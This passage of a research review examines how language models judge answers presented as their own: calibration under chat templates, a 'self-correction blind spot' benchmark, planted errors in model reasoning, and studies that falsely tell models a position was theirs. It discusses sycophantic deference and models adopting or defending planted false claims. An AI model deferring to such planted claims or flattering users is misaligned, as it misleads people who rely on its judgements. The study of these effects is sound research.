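Post-training increased the error in every model and on every measure. Adding the template, with the answer in the assistant turn, increased the average error further, but by much less. With P(True), post-training accounted for about 92% of the total increase from the base model to the ordinary chat version. With the other two measures, it accounted for about 70%. The template's effect was also less consistent, as it reduced the error in three of the six models with P(True).

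A likely reason that post-training damages calibration is that some of its methods do not reward accurate probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley, Goliński et al., 2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than the third, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and was badly calibrated. The first two kinds of training minimise a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but the training on preference pairs used no such penalty.

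On all three measures in the table, the version without a template is closer to the assistant version than to the user version. This complicates the idea of ownership. If the model's confidence rose because the answer was its own, the version without a template should resemble the user version, since neither places the answer in an assistant turn. Moving the answer into the user's turn reduces the error by 0.098 to 0.261, far more than the template had added. The gap between the assistant and user versions may therefore owe as much to lower confidence in the user's text as to higher confidence in the model's own. This evidence is indirect, because calibration error is not the same as confidence and a tuned model may behave oddly without the template it was trained on. An answer attributed to a third party, such as another model, would be a better point of comparison, but the study does not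 include one.

### Wording that changes with the role

The assistant and user versions of the prompts for the stated percentage and the verbal scale differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe position as the only difference. In the assistant version, given in their appendix, the user asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, while the user version says "the answer". The experiment therefore combines implicit attribution, through the turn, with explicit attribution, through the word "your", and cannot show how much each contributes.

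The two versions also open differently. The assistant version begins with an instruction to answer the question, while the user version introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)". That phrase doesn't indicate that the user believes the answer, and a reader could even think the answer came from an answer key. If the model read it that way, it should have been more confident in the user version, so this difference probably did not create the bias. The number of messages before the model's reply also differs, with three in one version and one in the other.

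*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording alone changes confidence scores. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their confidence in fixed answers to 99 trivia questions, then did so again under two other wordings of the request with the same meaning. The scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084 in absolute value. The average ownership bias on MMLU is roughly two to six times as large and always in the same direction, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing is unlikely to explain it. However, some of the smaller results, including the P(True) figure for GPT-5.2, are between 0.043 and 0.084. The word "your" also changes the meaning of the request, because it identifies the answer as the model's own.

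A fuller design would put the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and, in each case, ask about either "your answer" or "the answer", with the same opening and number of messages throughout. Having these four conditions instead of two would separate the effect of the turn from the effect of saying "your" rather than "the".

### The self-consistency explanation

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the bias as a form of self-consistency, in which the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it was confident, because otherwise it would have given a different answer. They reject sycophancy as the main influence because deference to the user should have made the models more confident in the user's answers, not less.

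The inference would be reasonable for an answer that the model had really chosen. If a model is right on 70% of such questions, the fact that it picked option B would, without other information, justify 70% confidence in B. But the experimenters attributed each of the four options to the model in turn. A model that relied only on this inference would give every option 70%, for a total of 280%.

Totals that large do occur in the assistant version, but they only weakly support the explanation because stated percentages add up to as much as 243% even in the user version. The results would also fit a simpler account, in which the model has learned from its training conversations that assistants usually stand by what they have written. Telling the model that the answer in its turn was inserted at random could help separate the two accounts. Any inference from its own choice should then disappear,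 while a learned habit might persist.

If models treat their earlier text as a sign of confidence, their confidence might also grow as they build on it. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of this over five turns, with 15 items per model. Stated confidence did not rise significantly in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it fell by 0.032 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test does not directly check for ownership bias, because it never presents the same text as someone else's. Confidence on factual and technical questions also started close to 100%, which left almost no room for it to rise.

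### Presenting the answer as the user's

To reduce the bias, the experimenters propose letting the model answer, then copying the answer into a user message and asking for the model's confidence there. This needs no further training. On MMLU, it reduced the average calibration error by about a third with P(True), by somewhat less with stated percentages, and by about half with the verbal scale. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as "up to 26%", which means 26 percentage points.) With the verbal scale, calibration was better than that of the base models. With stated percentages, the remaining error of 0.429 is still very large.

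The MMLU test makes the remedy look better than it is, though. Only a quarter of the answers in the test are right, so almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will improve its calibration. In ordinary use, a developer asks about the answer the model actually gave, which is right far more often. Suppose such answers are right 85% of the time and the model's confidence in them is 90%, which is 5 points too high. If presenting them as the user's lowers that confidence by 18 points, to 72%, it becomes 13 points too low.

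Some models are already underconfident about their own answers. Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash gave its answers an average P(True) of 0.776, although about 91% of them were right. Lowering that average would widen the gap. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found lower average calibration errors when answers were framed as the user's on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the open-ended MMLU questions, where the model rated a single answer instead of four listed options. Developers would have to check the effect on their own model and task.

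Wang and Stengel-Eskin's remedy is to have the model rate several competing answers and divide each rating by the total. If four ratings add up to 315%, an answer rated at 80% ends up at about 25%. This would remove ownership bias if the bias multiplied every rating by the same factor. It would not remove the bias when wrong answers rise from almost 0% to 60%, because no single factor applied to all the ratings produces that change.

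Another approach, used in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), is to give a model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, on the hypothesis that answering inflates confidence. With no answer in the conversation, the model has none to treat as its own. But the estimate covers the ten questions as a group, so a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

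## Errors that models correct in a user's message but not in their own

A model that is too confident in an answer shown as its own may also fail to correct it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported something similar in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether 9677 is prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685), but in a new conversation it correctly denied that 13 is a factor. When the models were shown their own false supporting claims in new conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% as false and GPT-4 87%.

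In the new conversation, the claim was no longer the model's own, it no longer had to support an earlier answer, and the question asked about it directly. Any of these changes could have helped. Later work also found errors that the models lacked the knowledge to correct. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) replaced the first wrong fact in 111 faulty answers with the right one. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact lowered it about as much, and the models knew the right fact in only 2 of the 111 cases. Still, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. None of these studies presented the same error as someone else's.

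### The same error in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench does make that comparison. The figures below come from its latest revision. It has three datasets of questions with wrong answers:

- SCLI5 has trivial errors, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1.
- GSM8K-SC has school mathematics problems. A language model put one mistake into each worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
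- PRM800K-SC has harder problems and more realistic mistakes. One asks how many ways a committee can sit around a table, and the faulty solution counts 60 orders for five people instead of 120.

In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a reply. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues an assistant turn that already contains the wrong answer. Another language model then judges whether the output reaches the right answer. Two other judge models agreed with it on 95.0% of a sample of 238 outputs.

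Tsui calls the difference between the conditions the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65. A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

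Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
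| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Dividing by the accuracy on the user's errors is meant to account for errors that the model cannot correct in either place, but it also means that very different gaps in accuracy can produce similar blind spots. Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 0.889 on PRM800K-SC, where its accuracy is 18.1% on the user's errors and 2.0% on its own. Qwen3-14B has a blind spot of 0.904 on puzzles about people swapping objects, where its accuracy is 99.6% on the user's errors and 9.6% on its own.

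Two commercial models also had blind spots. Claude 3.5 Haiku had blind spot scores of 0.157 on SCLI5, 0.629 on GSM8K-SC and 0.789 on PRM800K-SC. Claude Sonnet 4 had scores of 0.572, 0.328 and 0.344. Its largest blind spot was on SCLI5, which has the easiest questions. It corrected 99.7% of the user's errors there, so it clearly knew the answers, but it corrected only 42.7% of the errors in its own turn. This is probably because "The answer is 3" already completes a reply, so the model ends its turn there. The open models also varied widely on these questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

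### Errors the models really made

The benchmark's errors are prefilled into the models' responses, and the models would rarely have made most of them. Tsui therefore also took wrong answers that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had produced themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the type of question.

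The 4.3% to 10.8% is the share of missed errors that the model could correct when they appeared in the user's message. It is not the size of the blind spot, which compares accuracy on the same errors in two positions. The natural errors are all ones that the model missed in its own turn, so its accuracy there is zero by selection. If it corrected 6% of them in the user's message, the blind spot formula would give 1 − 0/0.06 = 1, and it would give the same result for 1% or 60%.

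The selection also makes the natural errors much harder to correct, because a model tends to make mistakes on questions that it cannot answer. Tsui inserted the other mistakes into school problems, which the model can usually solve. When Tsui left out two sets of very hard mathematics problems, the share of natural errors that the models corrected rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model can have the knowledge and still fail to use it. But the share due to the change of position could be smaller, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. A control that asked the question again without the wrong answer would show how often this happens.

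*Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites the blind spot as a reason to have a model review its output in a fresh session, but does not measure the blind spot. If a model like Tsui's three small ones gave 200 wrong answers, moving them to a user's message would let it correct about 9 to 22 of them. The number may differ for stronger models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) finds that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix.

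### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to how rarely corrections appear in post-training data. People who write example answers, or choose between answers, prefer polished ones without mistakes, so a model trained on their work gets few examples of a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however". They were rare in ordinary fine-tuning data but frequent in text from models trained by reinforcement learning. That method rewards a model for reaching the right answer, so it allows for mistakes along the way.

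The counts show only a correlation, so Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% in SCLI5, from 1.9% to 36.3% in GSM8K-SC, and from 2.0% to 23.2% in PRM800K-SC. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself, not just the answers to similar problems.

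The 76.0% slightly overstates the result on two of the datasets, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy on those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which by itself shrinks the measured blind spot. With the old accuracy in the formula, the new blind spot would be 0.44 instead of 0.35, still far below the original 0.97.

Two DeepSeek models trained on 600,000 reasoning examples had blind spots 84.1% smaller, on average, than the Llama models Tsui compared them with. Training on corrections therefore reduces the blind spot. This does not prove that a lack of corrections in the training data caused it, but such a lack would explain the results without assuming that models are attached to their own answers.

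### The effect of "Wait"

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without training. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC to 61.1% and 60.2%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait".

The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but needed a cue to start. But "Wait" itself makes a retraction likely, because in ordinary text it often comes just before someone takes back what they have said. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so it cannot show how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer.

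The result is also evidence against a strong attachment to the answer. The error and the word "Wait" are both in the model's own turn, as if the model had written them. If models defended an answer because it was theirs, adding one word should not make them abandon it so easily.

### Steering the model's internal state

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates from one layer to the next. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text. To steer a model, they shift the numbers along one of these directions while it is running, without changing the input text, and observe how its output changes.

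Tsui found a direction in the model's internal state that separates an error in the model's own turn from the same error in the user's message. While the model processed an error in its own turn, Tsui pushed the internal state along this direction, towards the state for a user's error. As a control, Tsui pushed equally hard in a random direction. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K-SC for pushes of moderate strength.

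| Model | Error in model's turn, no steering | Steering towards the user's role | Steering in a random direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |

Steering closed about 38% of the gap between the two positions in the Llama model and 18% in the Qwen model. Stronger steering raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.8%. Tsui computed the steering direction from GSM8K-SC alone, and it also worked on the other datasets, although Qwen's blind spot on SCLI5 was too small for a clear result. The experiment shows that the models' internal representation of role affects whether they correct an error, but much of the gap remains unexplained, and Tsui tested only two small models.

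Adding "Wait" greatly improved correction but hardly moved either model's internal state along the role direction, so it seems to work in another way.

At the strongest setting, the Llama model sometimes wrote the header that opens an assistant turn and then corrected the error, as if its own text were a message to answer. This suggests that the direction represents whose turn it is in the conversation. A model could represent that without representing that it wrote the answer.

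### Continuing a turn or checking a claim

Tsui therefore claims only that conversational role has an effect, not that authorship does. An answer in the model's own turn may already be complete, whereas a user's message containing a question and a wrong answer invites a comment or a new solution. Tsui doesn't ask the model to check anything in either condition, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in their work on ownership bias, asked about the answer directly in both versions.

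In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a part of the assistant turn marked as the model's thought. In some conditions, they added an exact copy to a user's message, the output of a calculator, or a system message labelled as memory. Every conversation ended with a request to check the reasoning so far and to name and correct any wrong result.

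They then counted how often the model explicitly identified the planted step as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the added copies raised this rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to point out the error before the request.

Repetition alone does not explain the increase. For Qwen2.5 72B on mathematics, a second copy inside the model's own thought raised the rate by only 6.7 points, while a copy in the memory block raised it by 53.3 points, from 16.7% to 70.0%.

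Further tests on the same model suggest that the wording of the label mattered more than the role. Putting brackets or a plain tag around the copy, with no role attached, raised the rate to between 33.3% and 40.0%. A system message with a meaningless tag reached only 30.0%. Changing that tag to "note" gave 50.0%, and changing it to "memory" gave 70.0%. The increase with "memory" was therefore not due only to moving the claim out of the assistant's role.

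The final answers show an even more important limit. Models can silently recalculate and reach the right answer without mentioning the wrong step.

| Model | Where the wrong step appears | Names the error | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | own thought only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | also in memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
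| Llama 3.3 70B | own thought only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | also in a user's message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | also in memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in final answers is statistically significant, though a test with 30 problems could miss even a real difference of ten points. On this evidence, moving the claim mainly affects whether a model points out the error, and has much less effect on whether it gets the answer right. Tsui measured whether models got the right answer, but did not ask them to check for mistakes. The two experiments therefore do not show the same blind spot, and part of Tsui's gap may disappear when someone asks the model to check.

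A separate test by Chen and colleagues did find a large gap in final answers. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B had previously solved, it adopted a planted wrong claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own thought, but at most 3.3% when it came from elsewhere. They report the 83.3% for only one model and one type of problem, and it is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% of right answers in the table. The resistance to outside claims was also easy to remove, as the model adopted the claim 70% of the time when the request included instructions to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

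### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model's internal state. They write the state after token $t$ as

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + f(h_{t-1}, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $f$ is the computation that the network adds. For each step, a matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in $h_{t-1}$ alters $h_t$. Multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix, $F_T$, for the effect over $T$ tokens. Its spectral radius, $\rho$, is the size of its largest eigenvalue and determines whether a disturbance grows or shrinks when the matrix is applied again and again. With a factor of 1.1, a disturbance grows to about 2.6 times its size after ten rounds. With 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.35.

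The derivation assumes that this equation describes the model, that no single step can amplify a change without limit, and that $F_T$ has one largest eigenvalue. Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that a blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because an error in the model's own output then never fades. They also derive how strongly a word such as "Wait" must disturb the internal state to trigger a correction. Its strength, $\kappa$, has to exceed

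$$\kappa^* = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

A further result, which assumes training steps of limited size, gives a condition under which reinforcement learning can teach self-correction.

The argument has serious problems. The derivation requires the addition in the equation to link one token to the next, but in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, it links one layer to the next at the same token. The proof also treats the user's error as a token in the text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. But Tsui inserted both as text, and the model processes both in the same way apart from their position and the role markers. The theory needs to explain why those differences should matter, but it gives no reason.

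The result for "Wait" is also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu illustrate it with $\rho = 0.95$, where the threshold is about 0.026 and "Wait" has a strength of about 0.243. According to their first result, a model with $\rho = 0.95$ has no blind spot to remove. For $\rho \geq 1$, where they expect a blind spot, they describe the threshold as meaningless. The proof also derives that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold and then concludes that it must be above it.

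Some reported measurements fit the main prediction. Two models trained on example answers had $\rho$ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two models trained by reinforcement learning had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%. However, any other difference between the two kinds of training could explain these results equally well.

### Models that reason before answering

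Tsui found small or even negative blind spots in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The clearest comparison uses Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without such reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it averaged 11.7% accuracy without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without reasoning raised accuracy to 86.8%, so most of the benefit of reasoning came from the model starting to reconsider. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error in all 57 trials, including those where the error appeared only in the model's own thought. Qwen3-30B still improved by 30 points when a copy appeared in memory, even though it was reasoning.

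A model with a small blind spot can still fail to correct many errors. One of the DeepSeek models, with 8 billion parameters, had a blind spot of 0.005 on PRM800K-SC, yet it failed to correct about half of the errors, whether they were in the user's message or its own.

Reasoning models also have trouble when a long stretch of their working is wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted such text into the unfinished reasoning of several open models. Some of it solved a different problem. Large models almost always recognised this text as irrelevant when asked to judge it, but they often carried on with it when it was in their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. In 28 of the 30 failures the researchers examined from the largest model, it had continued in the style of the inserted text.

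When the text addressed the right problem but contained mistakes, the models did poorly at both tasks, so there is less evidence of a special difficulty with their own reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy, but to no more than about half of what the models achieved without the inserted mistakes. Yang and colleagues used whole chains of faulty reasoning, often on difficult problems, which may be why a short cue helped less than it did in Tsui's benchmark.

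Most of these results come from open models released in 2025 or earlier. Outside researchers cannot repeat Tsui's test in its original form on recent Claude models because they no longer accept a prefill at the end of a request.

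## Telling a model in words that an answer was its own

Some developers now restrict prefills, but experimenters can still use explicit attribution with any chat model. They can write "your previous answer was 3" in a user message even if the model never gave that answer.

Wang and Koch did this with 78 moral dilemmas. In one, the model must choose who should get a hospital bed first in a pandemic: a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The model answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second). Wang and Koch treated the digit with the highest probability as the model's original position. They then attributed a different position to the model, using only digits with a probability above 0.01%, so that it was an answer the model had at least a small chance of giving.

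The new request repeated the dilemma and ended with the line "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other versions, "the user's" or "another AI assistant's" replaced "your". The model had to reply with a digit and a short justification. Wang and Koch counted the planted position as adopted if the model now gave a higher probability to it than to its original position.

### Adoption under three labels

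The table shows how often each model adopted the planted position.

| Model | "your previous answer" | "the user's previous answer" | "another AI assistant's previous answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
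| Phi-4 (14B) | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |

All eight models adopted the position more often when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another AI. None adopted it more often when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to them, so deference to users cannot explain the effect. However, the wording may understate that deference, because the attribution appears in a message from the user, who would normally write "my previous answer" rather than "the user's".

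The differences are much smaller in the lower five rows. Wang and Koch describe those five models as newer and suggest that training against sycophancy may have reduced the effect, but they did not test this. The split also doesn't clearly follow model age, because they group Phi-4, one of the five, with the older models elsewhere in the paper. The differences shrink less in relative terms than in absolute terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely adopted a planted position, but it did so nearly three times as often when the position was attributed to it rather than to another AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only about 1.6 times as often.

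Most of the models were less likely to adopt a planted position the further it was from the original one. Across all versions of the request, each extra step on the scale cut the odds of adoption by about 18% for GPT-4o and by almost half for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Preferring the answer labelled "your" may be rational here, because the model is asked for its own judgement on a question with no correct answer. If it really did answer 3 before, that is good evidence of its judgement, whereas another AI's answer is evidence only of what that AI thinks. The model's mistake is to believe a claim that the experimenter made up and that it cannot check.

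The result agrees with the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which seeing an earlier answer no longer had an effect once the message attributed it to another model. The evidence is mixed on whether such labels affect ratings of finished work. Khullar and colleagues found little effect, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the labels changed scores for identical content by 0.29 to 0.57 points.

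### The word "your"

The line attributing the answer to the model contains "your" but also opens with the directive "Note that". To separate their effects, Wang and Koch tested all four combinations on 20 of the dilemmas, using four models. The version without "your" or "Note that" was "An earlier response to this question was: 3."

Across all four models combined, adding or removing "your" changed the adoption rate significantly, while removing "Note that" from the full line did not. Wang and Koch conclude that the effect depends on "your". Only Qwen-3.7-Max fits that conclusion neatly, adopting 35.8% of the positions with "your" alone, 32.5% with the full line and 10.0% with neither. GPT-4o needed both parts, adopting 80.6% with the full line but only 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini responded little to either. GPT-4o also has little weight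 in the combined test because it had only 31 trials with the full line, compared with 120 for each of the other models.

The neutral version also provides the kind of baseline that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues lacked when they measured ownership bias. On the same 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 10.8% of the positions with the neutral line and 12.9% when they were attributed to another AI, so the full line with "your" raised adoption far above that baseline. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 23.3% with the neutral line, 19.2% when they were attributed to itself and 7.5% when they were attributed to another AI. Its apparent preference for its own answers therefore seems to come from adopting the other AI's answers less often than the neutral ones.

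Asking the newer models to consider a position swayed them much more than telling them they had already chosen it. In a related experiment, Wang and Koch replaced the line about a previous answer with "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully." GPT-5.4 then adopted the planted position 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% when told it was its own earlier answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 53.8% and 18.6%. GPT-4o adopted the position less often after the instruction (75.9%) than when told it was its own earlier answer (89.7%).

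The figures for the instruction are surprisingly high, given that it offers no reason to prefer position 3. The reply had to start with a digit, and the model may start with "3" simply because it was just asked to evaluate position 3. Adoption in these experiments therefore means that a digit became more likely, which can happen without any change in how the model weighs the dilemma.

### Whether an adopted position survives a challenge

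The adoption rates measure how easily a label can move a model to a new position, but not whether the model will then defend it. Wang and Koch tested this with the second request, in which they restated the planted position and argued for the original one. In the hospital bed case, if the planted position favoured the young adult, the argument might be that three children depend on the parent.

Seven of the eight models still gave the adopted position a higher probability than their original one in 26% (GPT-4o) to 47% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of cases. The eighth, Qwen-2.5, did so in 86%.

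Attribution did not affect whether a position survived. In GPT-4o, the survival rates for positions attributed to the model, the user and another AI were all about 24%, within one percentage point of each other. Wang and Koch found no significant differences in the other models that had adopted enough positions to compare. They conclude that attribution affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

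They also interpret the surviving positions as a kind of commitment, in which the model defends a position because it adopted that position a round earlier. The design cannot support this interpretation, because the second request is a fresh call with neither the model's first reply nor its justification, so the model has no record of adopting a position. The survival rate measures how a model responds to a single prompt containing a planted answer and an argument against it, using only cases in which a planted answer had already been enough to sway the model.

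In most of the models, a planted position gained more probability in the second request if the model had adopted it in the first. This would happen even without any commitment, because the same positions appear in both requests, and a position the model is nearly as likely to take as its original one is easier to plant and harder to dislodge.

It is also unclear whether the challenge still named different authors. According to the method section, it repeated the line from the first request, which would again credit the model, the user or another AI, but captions in the appendix describe the challenge as identical in all three cases. If the captions are right, the models saw the same wording each time, so the equal survival rates are not evidence about how a label affects defence.

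Even if the labels did differ, the comparison has two weaknesses, the first being the small number of cases. GPT-4o had 145 trials with each label and adopted 17.2% of the positions labeled as another AI's, or only about 25. A survival rate of 24% among 25 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 43%.

The other weakness is that the model adopts different positions under different labels, so equal survival rates can hide a real effect. Suppose that a model adopts 20 of 100 planted positions under any label, because they are close to its own view, and another 60 only if the line says "your". After a counterargument, it keeps 40% of the first 20 and 10% of the other 60, whatever the label. Survival would then be 40% for positions adopted as another AI's answer, but only (8 + 6)/80 = 17.5% for positions adopted as the model's own. If an experimenter found equal rates in this case,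 the word "your" must have made the model more likely to keep the positions it had adopted.

A fairer test would challenge every planted position under every label, whether or not the model had adopted it. Wang and Koch appear to have the data for this, because their regressions include the challenge for all trials. Continuing the original conversation would also help, because the model could then see its own justification for the planted position. Their experiment gives good evidence that calling an answer the model's own makes many models more likely to adopt it, but no evidence that it makes them defend the answer harder.

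### A counterargument labelled as the model's own

A self-label can even weaken a model's defence of the answer it has just given. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?* with 2,052 MMLU questions. They told a model to write a one-, three-, five- or ten-sentence argument for a wrong option. In a new session, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again.

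One version of the message said only that the reasoning supported another choice. The other added that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question. Both versions contained the same argument, which the model really had written. The table shows how often the models abandoned their correct answers, averaged over the four lengths.

| Model | Argument without a label | Argument labelled as the model's own | Difference in points |
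|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The label increased the rate at which all seven models gave up answers. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no room for an increase, because it gave up nearly every answer without the label. With the label, Qwen3.5 4B gave up about half of the answers it had kept when the argument was unlabelled. The effect was smaller in the larger Qwen models, but size alone does not determine it, since GPT-5.1 shows a larger effect than Gemma 4 26B.

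The model had just given the correct answer, and the message attributed the counterargument to the model too. In some cases, this label led the model to favour the counterargument, which would be hard to predict if models simply defended whatever was their own. A test that labels the challenge can therefore produce the opposite result from one that labels the current answer.

Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that the label appeals to self-consistency, making the model more inclined to defer to the answer it supposedly gave before. The results also fit a more ordinary explanation, which is that being told it once argued for a different answer to the same question gives the model evidence that its answers to that question are unreliable.

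Suppose that a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and that its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. It has answered B and now learns that it answered C in an earlier session. If the two answers are independent, its confidence in B should fall from 80% to

$$\frac{0.80 \times \frac{0.20}{3}}{2 \times 0.80 \times \frac{0.20}{3} + 2 \times \left(\frac{0.20}{3}\right)^2} \approx 0.46$$

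and C is now just as likely. The two terms in the denominator cover the cases in which one of the two answers is right and those in which both are wrong. An unlabelled argument gives the model no such reason for doubt, because anyone can write an argument for a wrong option. The inference goes wrong only because the label leaves out an important fact, which is that the experimenters had ordered the model to argue for that option.

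Nikeghbal and colleagues never credited the argument to anyone else, so any named source might have made it just as persuasive.

One test did vary who had actually written the argument, giving each model unlabelled ten-sentence arguments by the other six models. These overturned 48.6% of correct answers on average, compared with 50.2% for the models' own unlabelled arguments. Some models responded more to their own arguments and some to those of others. For example, Qwen3.5 4B gave up its correct answers less often when another model had written the argument, by 10.2 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B gave them up more often, by 4.0 points. The models also differed in how persuasively they wrote, so the test does not isolate a model's response to its own style. But it gives no sign that models are generally swayed more by their own text when nothing identifies the author.

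Nikeghbal and colleagues also found that the subject of the question made a large difference. Averaged over models, lengths and labels, the models abandoned 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes but only 20.9% on elementary mathematics. The models were also more likely to abandon first answers that contained more hedging. Wang and Koch's adoption rates come entirely from moral dilemmas, where a model has the weakest grounds for keeping its answer, and might be lower for factual questions.

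### False claims about a choice that the model can see

In both studies, the message referred to an earlier occasion that the model could not look up. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested what happens when the conversation includes a record of what actually happened. The design comes from research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected.

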